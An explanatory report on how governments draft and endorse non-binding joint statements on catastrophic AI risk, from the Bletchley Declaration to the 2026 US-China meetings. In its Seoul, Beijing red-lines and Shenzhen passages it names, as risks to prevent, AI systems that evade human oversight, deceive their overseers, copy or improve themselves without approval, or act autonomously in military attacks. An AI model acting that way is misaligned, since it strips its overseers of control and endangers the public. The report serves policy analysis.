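# Joint international statements on catastrophic AI risk: how they are made and what they change

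## What a joint statement on catastrophic AI risk is

A joint statement is a text without legal force that two or more governments agree on and publish as their common position. Since November 2023, governments have issued several about artificial intelligence. Some came out of summits of several dozen countries, while others were matching announcements by the United States and China after their presidents met. The best known is *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK Government published in 2023 during a two-day meeting at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

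Supporters of joint statements on catastrophic AI risk hope these texts will make costly policies easier to propose, even though they don't oblige any company to stop training a model or any parliament to pass a law. For example, a minister who wants compulsory testing of new AI models would be in a stronger position if her own government and its rivals had already signed a statement that these models could do enormous damage. Whether joint statements have this effect is an empirical question, and answering it requires knowing which texts count and what a government commits to by endorsing one.

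### The forms

Press reports call almost any diplomatic text an "agreement". The forms differ in who has to answer for the words.

Every government listed in a declaration accepts the whole text. The Bletchley Declaration lists the countries represented at the meeting but has no signatures, although people usually say that the governments "signed" it. Countries can easily join later, and one line at the foot of the page records that New Zealand did.

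A chair's statement is a summary that a meeting's host issues alone, and the other participants need not endorse it. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), from the same summit, goes much further than the declaration. It includes the ideas that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume models dangerous until developers prove them safe, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have an infallible off-switch. Britain attributed some of these ideas to "multiple participants" and others to nobody, so a reader can't tell how many participants supported each one. A chair's statement lets a host record bolder ideas, but no other government has to defend them.

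The term can also cover firmer statements. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), another chair's statement from Bletchley, reports an understanding among a smaller, named group of ten countries, the European Union and the leading Western AI companies. The group did not include China.

Parallel readouts are separate accounts of one meeting, which each government publishes in its own words, with no shared text. After the Washington summit of September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted by The Korea Times in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's official news agency, Xinhua, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The rest of the sentence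 is nearly identical in both, including the stated purpose of exchanging views on "risks and benefits", which suggests that negotiators agreed on the other wording and left the name open. According to CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House also claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's list does not include this. A cautious reader treats only what appears in both readouts as agreed.

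A resolution of the United Nations General Assembly comes from the organisation itself rather than from a list of endorsers. Member states vote on it or adopt it without a vote. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which was led by the United States and covered only non-military uses. No other form of joint statement reaches as many countries, but a sponsor who wants the support of all 193 members has to find language they can all accept. On most subjects, including AI, General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations.

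### What "non-binding" means

The Bletchley Declaration is a communiqué and not a treaty, according to Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had served as the British Prime Minister's representative for the summit. Dawn Butler, a member of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him whether the declaration was binding at a hearing on 8 November 2023, a week after the summit (transcript published as *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). He replied that it was "the sense of the countries" and created no formal obligations on anyone beyond being a public statement.

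No parliament ratifies a joint statement, and no court can hear a complaint about a breach. A government that changes its mind does not have to give notice. Butler then raised the companies' promise to let governments test new models before release. Clifford said, "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow," but added that Britain believed the companies were acting in good faith.

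A joint statement is legally binding if its wording and circumstances show that the governments meant to take on legal duties, even if it is titled a "declaration" or "communiqué". In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that meeting minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding international agreement. Drafters who want to avoid legal duties choose their verbs accordingly. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but they never write that anyone "shall" do anything, and they allow for approaches that differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

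Non-binding texts vary in substance. At Bletchley, governments also wrote that they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, a statement that anyone could check a year later. They did meet, in Seoul. Where Britain needed precise terms, it negotiated them in separate agreements. Clifford told the committee that access to the models of three leading laboratories depended on such agreements, which he described as very complex because of the commercial and security secrets involved. That kind of detail does not belong in a declaration, so its absence is little evidence of whether the endorsers were serious.

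In the Chair's Summary, the UK Government noted that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing eventually. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a binding treaty on AI at the time, but its subject was human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than catastrophic risk.

### Catastrophic risk and frontier AI

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI, through misuse or accident, causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. As an example of misuse, Clifford described to the committee a terrorist who could not previously build a biological weapon but does so with a model's help. He also asked what happens to human control as societies hand more of their economic and social processes to AI systems.

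The Bletchley text refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It does not specify how many deaths, or how much loss of control, would make a harm catastrophic rather than serious.

"AI safety" is a broader term than "catastrophic AI risk", and the two are easy to confuse. When the committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was. He also said that how broadly to define "safety" was one of the big questions the summit had left open. Governments can therefore sincerely endorse a text about safe and trustworthy AI without taking a position on catastrophic risk.

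Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Clifford said that the definition had been contentious before the summit and called the declaration the first shared statement on it. The governments settled on highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They added narrower systems with dangerous capabilities, which would presumably include a specialised tool for designing pathogens. The word "today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, the definition now covers many ordinary products. It is more useful to read "today's" as whatever the current date is, so that the definition covers only the few most capable models, and most people now use "frontier AI" this way.

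### Governments are not the only signatories

Much of the public argument about AI catastrophe has taken place in open letters, which are different from joint statements. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a single sentence placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. In June 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about dangers they saw at work.

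People who sign such letters speak for themselves, or at most for a firm, and can use a word like "extinction" without a foreign ministry's approval. A government that endorses a statement has to make it consistent with its other policies, and opponents can quote it back to ministers for years. Within a week of the summit, for example, members of parliament were asking Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative, what the text committed the country to.

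Expert reports are an intermediate case. At Bletchley, the governments agreed to support a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics from outside government. Clifford called this a "track 2" process, the diplomats' term for talks among experts who do not formally represent their states. A finding in such a report is evidence about AI, and it becomes a government's position only if that government adopts it.

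### The main texts

The table lists the main texts from November 2023 to November 2026. In the last column, general language about risk, trust or safety does not count as naming catastrophic harm.

The details of the New Delhi summit of February 2026 come from CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, a summary by a civil-society project on digital policy. The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026 is the hardest row to classify. The American account is a television interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement between the two presidents. The Chinese account is a Xinhua report, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi instead calls on both sides to keep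 AI under human control.

| Date and text | Form | Who endorsed it | Does it name catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley Declaration | Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand from October 2024 | Yes: "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| May 2024, Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Two declarations, one by leaders and one by ministers | Leaders: ten countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU, without China | Not by that word. Ministers wrote of "severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight |
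| November 2024, Biden and Xi in Lima | Parallel readouts | US and China | No. Both affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| February 2025, Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Declaration | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China; not the US or the UK | No |
| February 2026, New Delhi declaration | Declaration, expressly voluntary and non-binding | 91 countries and international organisations | Not among the seven themes in CADE's summary |
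| September 2026, Trump and Xi in Washington | Parallel readouts | US and China | No. Both refer to "risks and benefits" and to a channel for incidents |
| November 2026, Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Separate accounts: an interview and a news agency report | US and China, each in its own words | No. The US account concerns humans in major military decisions; the Chinese one, human control of AI |

New Delhi's 91 endorsements can't be compared directly with Bletchley's 28, because the 91 include international organisations such as the International Fund for Agricultural Development. A statement with more endorsers is also not necessarily more strongly worded. The plainest wording about catastrophe is the oldest, and the two large summits after Seoul turned mainly to access, development and inclusion. That shift might reflect the hosts' priorities more than a change in any government's view of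 the danger.

The American and Chinese announcements are narrower and never mention catastrophe, but an AI system that launches a major attack by itself would be a very clear case of lost control. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Udinmwen pointed out that neither government had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

Readers can judge each row of this table by asking how the governments agreed the statement, whom it addresses at home, and what it changed. On the first question, a sentence that rival delegations fought over is better evidence of what they think than one they copied from an earlier communiqué. On the second, the UK Government's press release *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), issued on the summit's opening day, quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak crediting the result to "the UK's leadership",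 a phrase that appeals more to British readers than to Chinese ones. The third question is the hardest to answer, because much of what follows a statement was already under way. Clifford counted the companies' promise of pre-release testing among the summit's main achievements, but he also told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that three leading laboratories had agreed that summer, months before the declaration, to give the British government access to their models.

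## Choosing the form and the signatories

Before drafting begins, a government that wants a joint statement has to decide which governments to invite, whether all of them must agree before the text comes out, and whether to put everything into one document. These choices limit how strong the wording can be, and they are awkward to reverse once the invitations have gone out. A prior question is why governments use statements for a danger they call catastrophic when they could negotiate a treaty.

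### Why governments prefer informal texts

The political scientist Charles Lipson gave the standard explanation for why governments choose informal agreements in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). A government that signs a treaty stakes its country's reputation on keeping its word, which it may not want to do. An informal agreement lets it avoid a formal, visible pledge and the political trouble of ratification. The government can also move quickly and quietly, and revise or drop the deal later. Lipson still thought informal agreements could be important. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with one.

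Much of this fits AI well. A treaty takes time and needs the support of two-thirds of the US Senate. A week after the Bletchley Declaration, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he had arrived in his department only ten weeks earlier. He thought speed mattered because he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4. Lipson's point about quietness fits less well, since governments publish joint statements to be noticed.

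Informality also helps when nobody knows what the technology will look like in three years. A government may then refuse a fixed legal duty but accept a text it can revisit. An informal text also gives no foreign court or inspector authority over the government's companies. Governments with very different interests, such as one whose companies train frontier models and one that only buys access to them, can endorse the same text for different reasons.

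An organiser who gives up on a treaty can still use precise wording. A non-binding statement could, for example, name the tests a model should pass before release.

The obvious objection to a joint statement is that governments can easily endorse it and then ignore it. When a government fights its own parliament to ratify a treaty, its partners learn something about its intentions. A joint statement involves no such fight, so partners can't tell which of the governments endorsing it mean to comply.

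Lipson gives a good example of how an informal promise holds up over time. In March 1981 the US State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" SALT II, an arms control treaty that the Senate had never ratified, if the Soviet Union did the same. The Reagan administration argued about this for another year, and Reagan confirmed the position only in May 1982, while still attacking the treaty and leaving it unclear which parts he would observe. He repeated the promise in June 1985, but accused Moscow of irreversible violations and reserved the right to respond. The promise lasted more than four years without a vote in Congress, though its content was never very clear.

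A vague text can also make parties appear to agree when they don't. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a set of Basic Principles for relations between the superpowers, which the political scientist Alexander George called "a pseudoagreement". Lipson recounts that the document gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet position on competition in other regions.

The objection matters more for some goals than for others. A statement may be enough to establish a common definition of frontier AI, because nobody gains by secretly using a different one. A statement alone is a poor safeguard when governments want each other to hold back a dangerous model, since whoever breaks the promise might gain a lead. At Bletchley the governments mostly kept to easier tasks, such as the definition and a joint scientific report.

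### Two governments or many

*Rational Design*, by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, contrasts international bodies that seek very wide membership, such as the World Trade Organization and the World Health Organization, with those that deliberately restrict it, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Group of Eight.

The case for a small group of signatories is that very few countries build the dangerous AI systems. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that companies develop frontier AI in the United States, to a small extent in China, and "basically nowhere else", so "you don't really need much of the rest of the world". If he is right, a statement by the United States and China would cover most of the danger, and only those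 two would have to agree on it.

But the other 190 or so countries would suffer from an AI catastrophe too, and they have no say in a text agreed between two rivals. Clifford told the committee that the division between "AI takers and AI makers" came up a lot at Bletchley, along with the question of where the global south fits in. A large meeting can also be easier for the rivals, because each endorses the host's text and neither has to be seen conceding to the other.

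In September 2024, South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), separate from the AI Seoul Summit that May. The participants agreed that humans, not AI, should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons, but China declined to endorse the text, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi and Biden both affirmed human control over nuclear use in their parallel readouts from Lima, so China probably didn't object to that idea itself. It may have preferred to grant the point to the United States directly, or it may have disliked something else in the Seoul text, which also covered international law, human oversight and risk assessment.

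### Unanimity or voluntary endorsement

Under unanimity, every participant can block the text. Under voluntary endorsement, the host publishes a text and lists whichever governments accept it.

A host may have to choose between stronger wording and more signatories. Suppose five governments are considering a text whose strength is rated from 1, a remark that AI is important, to 10, a promise to halt dangerous training runs. Each government will endorse anything up to its limit, and the limits are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. If all five must agree, the text can't go above 2, but if endorsement is voluntary, the host can publish a text at 6 and collect three signatures.

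The last column of the table adds the assumption that companies in the country with a limit of 2 build 60% of the world's frontier AI and that companies in each of the other four countries build 10%.

| Strength of the text | Signatures | Share of frontier AI in the signatory countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40% |
| 6 | 3 | 30% |
| 7 | 2 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |

If the host multiplies strength by the number of signatures, the text at 6 scores 18 and the unanimous text at 2 scores 10. But this treats the five governments as equals. If the host instead multiplies strength by the signatories' share of frontier AI, the text at 6 scores 1.8 and the unanimous text wins with 2.0. More generally, suppose the reluctant country's share is *s* and the other four split the rest evenly. The three signatories at 6 then hold three-quarters of the rest, so their text scores 6 × ¾ × (1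 − *s*), which falls below 2 once *s* passes five-ninths, or about 56%.

This arithmetic shouldn't be used to run a summit. A leading AI power that signs the unanimous text at 2 may be promising only what it already planned to do, in which case that text changes nothing either. But a majority of governments can sign a fairly strong text that still leaves out most frontier development. Counting signatures won't reveal this, so it is more useful to check who hasn't signed.

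The example also leaves out that a government's limit may depend on who else signs. A leading power might accept a 5 if its rival does and only a 2 if it doesn't, which is a good reason to have rivals negotiate together. Some governments also have a minimum. If the government with a limit of 9 refuses to sign anything below 3, no text can satisfy all five.

Requiring unanimity can still produce a joint statement, but it limits what the statement can say. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States and China, decides by consensus. Its first ministerial meeting on AI ended in a joint statement despite disagreements over some of the wording, as Yoo (2025) reported in *APEC AI ministerial meeting reaches joint statement in welcome sign*. The ministers emphasised innovation, connectivity and a secure digital ecosystem, which is roughly what the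 example would lead us to expect. Because every member agreed to the statement, reporters had no refusals to cover.

People who work on military AI face the same trade-off. At the Seoul military summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that "we will never have the whole world on board", according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research was more worried about losing countries. He defended small steps, arguing that many governments won't engage if the process goes "too fast, too soon", according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*.

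### One text or several

A host can avoid part of the problem by issuing more than one text. In the example, all five governments could endorse a text at 2, and three of them could also endorse another at 6. Britain did something like this at Bletchley.

The first day was open to all participants and produced the declaration. Britain split the second day into two meetings. The Technology Secretary chaired a meeting of ministers from all 28 countries, including China, who agreed to produce the scientific report. Prime Minister Sunak chaired a separate session on security and model testing, which Clifford called "like-mindeds-only". The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea attended, along with nine AI companies. That session led to the chair's statement on testing models before release.

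Aaron Bell, a member of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked about reports that China had refused to sign up to the testing. Clifford replied that there had been no disagreement, because Britain had never meant to include China in that conversation. He gave two main reasons. Chinese AI companies didn't serve customers outside China and Western ones didn't serve customers inside it, so each group of governments had its own companies to deal with. The testing was also "quite intrusive", and he thought it suited countries with shared values and long-standing security co-operation, which Britain did not have with China. He added that China already controlled its own companies more strictly than any Western country did, partly for political reasons. He hoped the two systems' standards would converge even if the testing stayed separate.

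Clifford was defending his own summit, and an organiser might also say "it was always the intention" after a refusal. But the security argument is convincing even without his testimony. American companies were very unlikely to let Chinese officials test whether an unreleased model could help with cyber-attacks, whatever Beijing wanted. The argument about separate markets is weaker. Bell pointed out that the separation might not last, and even if it did, a pathogen designed with a Chinese model would spread beyond China.

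This design meant that nobody found out how much testing China would have accepted, but it let the smaller group continue its work. The chair's statement from Bletchley, a summary for which only Britain was responsible, led to a jointly endorsed text six months later. At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which explicitly refers to the chair's statement.

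### Who withheld a signature, and why

China signed neither main text at the AI Seoul Summit. It sent no official to the leaders' session, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024), a think tank. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' session the next day. The foundation seems mistaken in writing that they signed the ministerial statement. The preamble of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists the 27 signatory countries, and China is not among them. The Independent also reported that China took part in the talks without signing.

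The subject may explain this. According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), ministers agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risk and on guidelines for testing and evaluation. Britain had already kept model testing away from China at Bletchley. This is an inference from the text, not an explanation from China.

The military summits offer a clearer comparison, because China considered two texts of different strength in the same series. It endorsed what DW called a "modest" call to action at The Hague in 2023, then declined the more concrete Seoul text in September 2024. India and Israel attended the Seoul meeting but also didn't sign. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) attributes China's decision to "likely" strategic reasons, which is a broad explanation.

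The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025, but China and India did. Britain in effect called the text too weak: a government spokesperson said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't do enough on the "harder questions" of national security, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*.

The United States declined to set out its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance had told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as the BBC reported in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans reportedly disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity. France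 could hardly have satisfied both governments by making the text slightly stronger or weaker. Britain did sign separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, which it could do because the summit offered several texts.

The United States and China then both refused to endorse the declaration at the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. It was the first REAIM text that neither country endorsed. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries endorsed it, according to *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026). They included Britain, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea (RBC-Ukraine, *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*). By 26 February the number had reached 40, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul text and more than 50 for the one from The Hague, according to the S. Rajaratnam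 School of International Studies (RSIS, 2026).

The reported reasons came from people at the meeting rather than from Washington or Beijing. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That could explain why the list of signatories was short, and perhaps why the United States wasn't on it, but it doesn't explain China's absence. Dawn also describes governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. This explanation applies to both powers. If it is right, careful drafting can't do much, because each would want assurance about the other before limiting itself.

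### New Delhi: an endorsement and a rejection

Two weeks later both powers endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, had told the summit on Friday 20 February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration came out the next day with the United States among the signatories. According to the Indian government, India had planned to release it on the Friday but waited a day to gain as many signatories as possible (Aletihad, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, 2026).

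The two American positions are compatible. Kratsios objected to "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to the fuller quotation in ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and the declaration creates neither. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks, and suggests that Washington may be open to that kind of co-operation while opposing binding rules and new governing bodies.

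This can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris declaration wasn't binding either. The New Delhi text also has more about national sovereignty and industry-led measures than the Paris one, and the United States had other business with India. On the same Friday the two countries signed a bilateral declaration promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", and Kratsios used the summit to promote American AI exports. With so much to gain from good relations with India, the United States had little reason to strain them by rejecting a text that committed it to almost nothing.

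Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with what it said in Paris. On security, the New Delhi text notes only that it "remains important" to understand "potential security aspects", which hardly addresses the harder questions Britain had raised a year earlier. Either the British government was now willing to accept less, or the reason it gave in Paris was not its only one. Reporters in Paris had asked whether Britain was simply following the American lead. A government's stated reason for refusing is evidence of its views, but the government also chooses that reason with its audience in mind.

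China endorsed the text although it was "all but absent" from the summit, which coincided with Chinese New Year, according to Perrigo. Voluntary endorsement doesn't require a government to attend the full meeting, so a long list of endorsers is easier to assemble, but each name on it is less informative.

It is unclear what the extra day achieved. On the Friday, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expected at least 70 signatories, and on the Saturday he announced many more. But 70 was a minimum, and some of the others may already have agreed by the Friday.

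Press reports then gave several different totals, most of which fit together:

- On 21 February the total was 86 countries and two international organisations, or 88 endorsers, as TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) correctly had it. The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Aletihad gave the 86 countries alone, and ThePrint called all 88 "countries".
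- Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next few days. This brought the total to 91, as IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).
- The Indian embassy in Belgrade published a copy of the AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration with 89 names. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it probably dates from in between.

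The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) has a headline that doesn't match the official figure of 88 in its own article. The same article says that about 118 countries took part in the summit, so a fair number must have attended without endorsing, though they aren't named in the official list. For comparison with Bletchley's 28 countries, the right figure is 86, which excludes the two organisations and the three countries that joined later.

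## Drafting and agreeing the words

Officials settle most of the wording of a joint statement before ministers arrive at the summit. They work by email and in closed meetings, and they rarely publish their drafts. Outsiders can see part of how governments drafted the AI statements from two sources, a copy of the Bletchley draft that Bloomberg saw two weeks before the summit and the forms that the European Union fills in whenever it endorses a text.

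### From soundings to a frozen text

The host leader's personal envoy, known as a sherpa, first asks other governments what they could accept. Ideally this happens before anyone writes anything down, because a government can more easily drop an objection it hasn't put in writing. Britain's two sherpas for Bletchley were Clifford and Jonathan Black, a civil servant on leave. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Clifford said he had done "a lot of work with the Chinese Government", and some track 2 work, while preparing the summit.

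The host then writes the first draft, which gives it an advantage because every other government has to ask for changes, and phrases that nobody objects to stay in. Britain's draft for Bletchley was dated 16 October 2023, according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). Officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October. That schedule gave the other governments nine days to comment and left a week before the summit.

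Each government sends comments, usually after its foreign ministry has consulted the ministries for industry, security and justice. The European Union's process has an extra layer because the European Commission endorses texts on behalf of the member states and consults them in two steps. For the New Delhi summit, the first step was a notice dated 15 January 2026, about a month beforehand, which is listed in a public register (Austrian Parliament, *Commission's intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). The second step, four weeks later, was approval of the finished text (Austrian Parliament, *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union*, 2026).

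When governments disagree, negotiators put the disputed words in square brackets, as in this invented example: "potential for serious [, even catastrophic,] harm". The brackets show everyone what is still open, which helps governments trade. One might give up its brackets in the third paragraph if another concedes a point in the seventh. Negotiators call the text "clean" when no brackets remain.

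A host can close the text with a silence procedure, under which the draft stands unless someone objects before a deadline. The United Nations General Assembly used one in 2020, when the pandemic kept delegates from meeting, and gave them at least 72 hours to object. The procedure favours the host because a government with mild doubts has to speak up, and a ministry that misses the email counts as agreeing. It isn't clear whether any AI summit host used this method.

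The EU's member states approved the Paris text through a written procedure that gave them no way to change it. On 5 February 2025, officials in Brussels asked each of them to "answer YES or NO" by noon the next day, according to the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government that disliked a sentence could only attach a statement of its own. Officials extended the deadline twice, and every delegation had voted in favour by 19:09 on 6 February, according to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025). The extensions suggest that at least one government needed more time, though perhaps only to find the right person to approve the text.

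After that the text is frozen, because if one government reopened a sentence, others would reopen theirs. The host then fills in the blanks. A copy of the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) from 7 February still has "XX countries" in its first line. Four days later the French president's office, the Élysée (2025), published the statement with "over 100 countries" instead.

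### Preparation outside government

Scientists from rival countries had begun their own talks by the time of the Bletchley summit. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, track 2 meetings of senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The group first met near Oxford in October 2023 and issued a statement shortly before the summit. The statement probably came too late to shape the declaration, because the British draft of 16 October already contained the words "even catastrophic, harm", but some of the scientists may have spoken to officials earlier.

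The group's second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, is a better test of influence. The participants proposed several red lines for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, ministers in Seoul listed among the severe risks "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission", according to the copy in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers' text also covers two of the participants' other red lines, helping people build weapons of mass destruction and deceiving a system's overseers.

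This doesn't prove that anyone copied from the Beijing statement. People who test models for dangerous abilities already used "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a technical term, and both groups could have taken it from them. Bengio also led the scientific report that the Bletchley summit had commissioned, whose interim version came out days before the Seoul summit and covered similar ground. Only the Seoul drafts or a negotiator's account could settle the question. If the Beijing meeting did influence the ministers, they weren't the ones who mattered most to its main purpose, because Chinese scientists backed the red lines but China didn't sign the official text that most resembles them.

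The scientific report was supposed to give governments a shared set of facts. Britain had proposed it in a paper sent with the October draft, so delegations had at least two weeks to consider it. The panel would summarise existing research rather than do its own. Clifford cautiously compared it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does the same for climate science. But governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, whereas Bengio and his co-authors had the final say over their text.

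Clifford told the committee that a small secretariat would "physically type the report" and the nominated experts would provide the expertise. Britain had asked countries not to nominate people with big commercial interests. Aaron Bell asked whether the report would be out of date by the time 28 people had agreed on it. Clifford said the next summit would be held after six months instead of 12 because of this worry.

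Because governments didn't have to approve the report's wording, it could be more frank, but they also didn't have to stand by it. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed that they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The larger group of ministers wrote only that they "note the publication" of the interim version and looked forward to the final one before the Paris summit. The final version came out on time, in January 2025, but the Paris statement doesn't mention it. Nor does the New Delhi declaration, although a second edition had come out earlier in the same month as the declaration.

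### Verbs, hedges and borrowed phrases

The verb is usually the most informative word in a diplomatic sentence. There is no official ranking of these verbs, but negotiators rank them roughly in this order, from strongest to weakest.

| Verb | What a government accepts by using it | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| commit | It will do the thing | Seoul ministers: "we are committed to promoting AI education" |
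| resolve | It firmly intends to | Bletchley: "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" |
| plan | It intends to, for now | Seoul ministers: "plan to collaborate" on risk thresholds |
| recognise, acknowledge | Something is true or important | New Delhi: "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" |
| note, take note of | Something exists | New Delhi: "take note of" a charter on access to AI |

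In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, ministers wrote that they "are committed" to four things: supporting innovation, widening access to AI resources, promoting education and advancing AI technologies. They never used the word about a risk. On severe risks, they recognised, acknowledged, noted and planned. Yet the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced that "27 nations commit to work together on severe AI risks". Someone who read only the press release would think the ministers had promised more than they did.

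Hedges also soften commitments. In the UK Government's published text of the Bletchley Declaration, "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear a total of five times. The clearest example is the promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which qualifies only the commitment to act. The most common hedge in the New Delhi text is "voluntary", which appears ten times in fewer than a thousand words.

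Negotiators also save time by reusing agreed language, which is wording that governments have already accepted elsewhere. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had "safe, secure, and trustworthy" in its title. The General Assembly put the same three adjectives in the title of its resolution the following March, and ministers in Seoul used them in May. Governments wrote "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" in Paris and "secure, trustworthy and robust" in New Delhi. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" don't appear in the New Delhi declaration either. Because the original phrase had become so standard, negotiators probably left out "safe" deliberately.

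Constructive ambiguity is deliberately vague wording that each side can read in its own way. At Bletchley the governments wrote of "alignment with human intent" without specifying whose intent. Clifford told the committee that alignment meant a system's actions matching its user's intentions. Officials in China, which has stricter controls on AI companies, might think first of the state's intentions, but both sides could endorse the phrase. When no phrase is vague enough, governments can give separate accounts, as the United States and China did over "super intelligence".

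### Bletchley's sentence on catastrophic harm

One sentence made the Bletchley Declaration famous, and almost every part of it is a compromise.

The Bletchley Declaration's sentence on catastrophic harm opens with "There is potential for" and gives no probability or date. In the previous sentence, the governments wrote "We are especially concerned" about risks in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, but this sentence has no "we" and doesn't attribute the belief to anyone.

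The next phrase, "serious, even catastrophic, harm", lets a cautious government say it agreed that the harm might be serious and that "even" marks catastrophe as the extreme case. A more worried government can quote "catastrophic". According to Milligan and Deutsch, Sunak had been pushing for that label.

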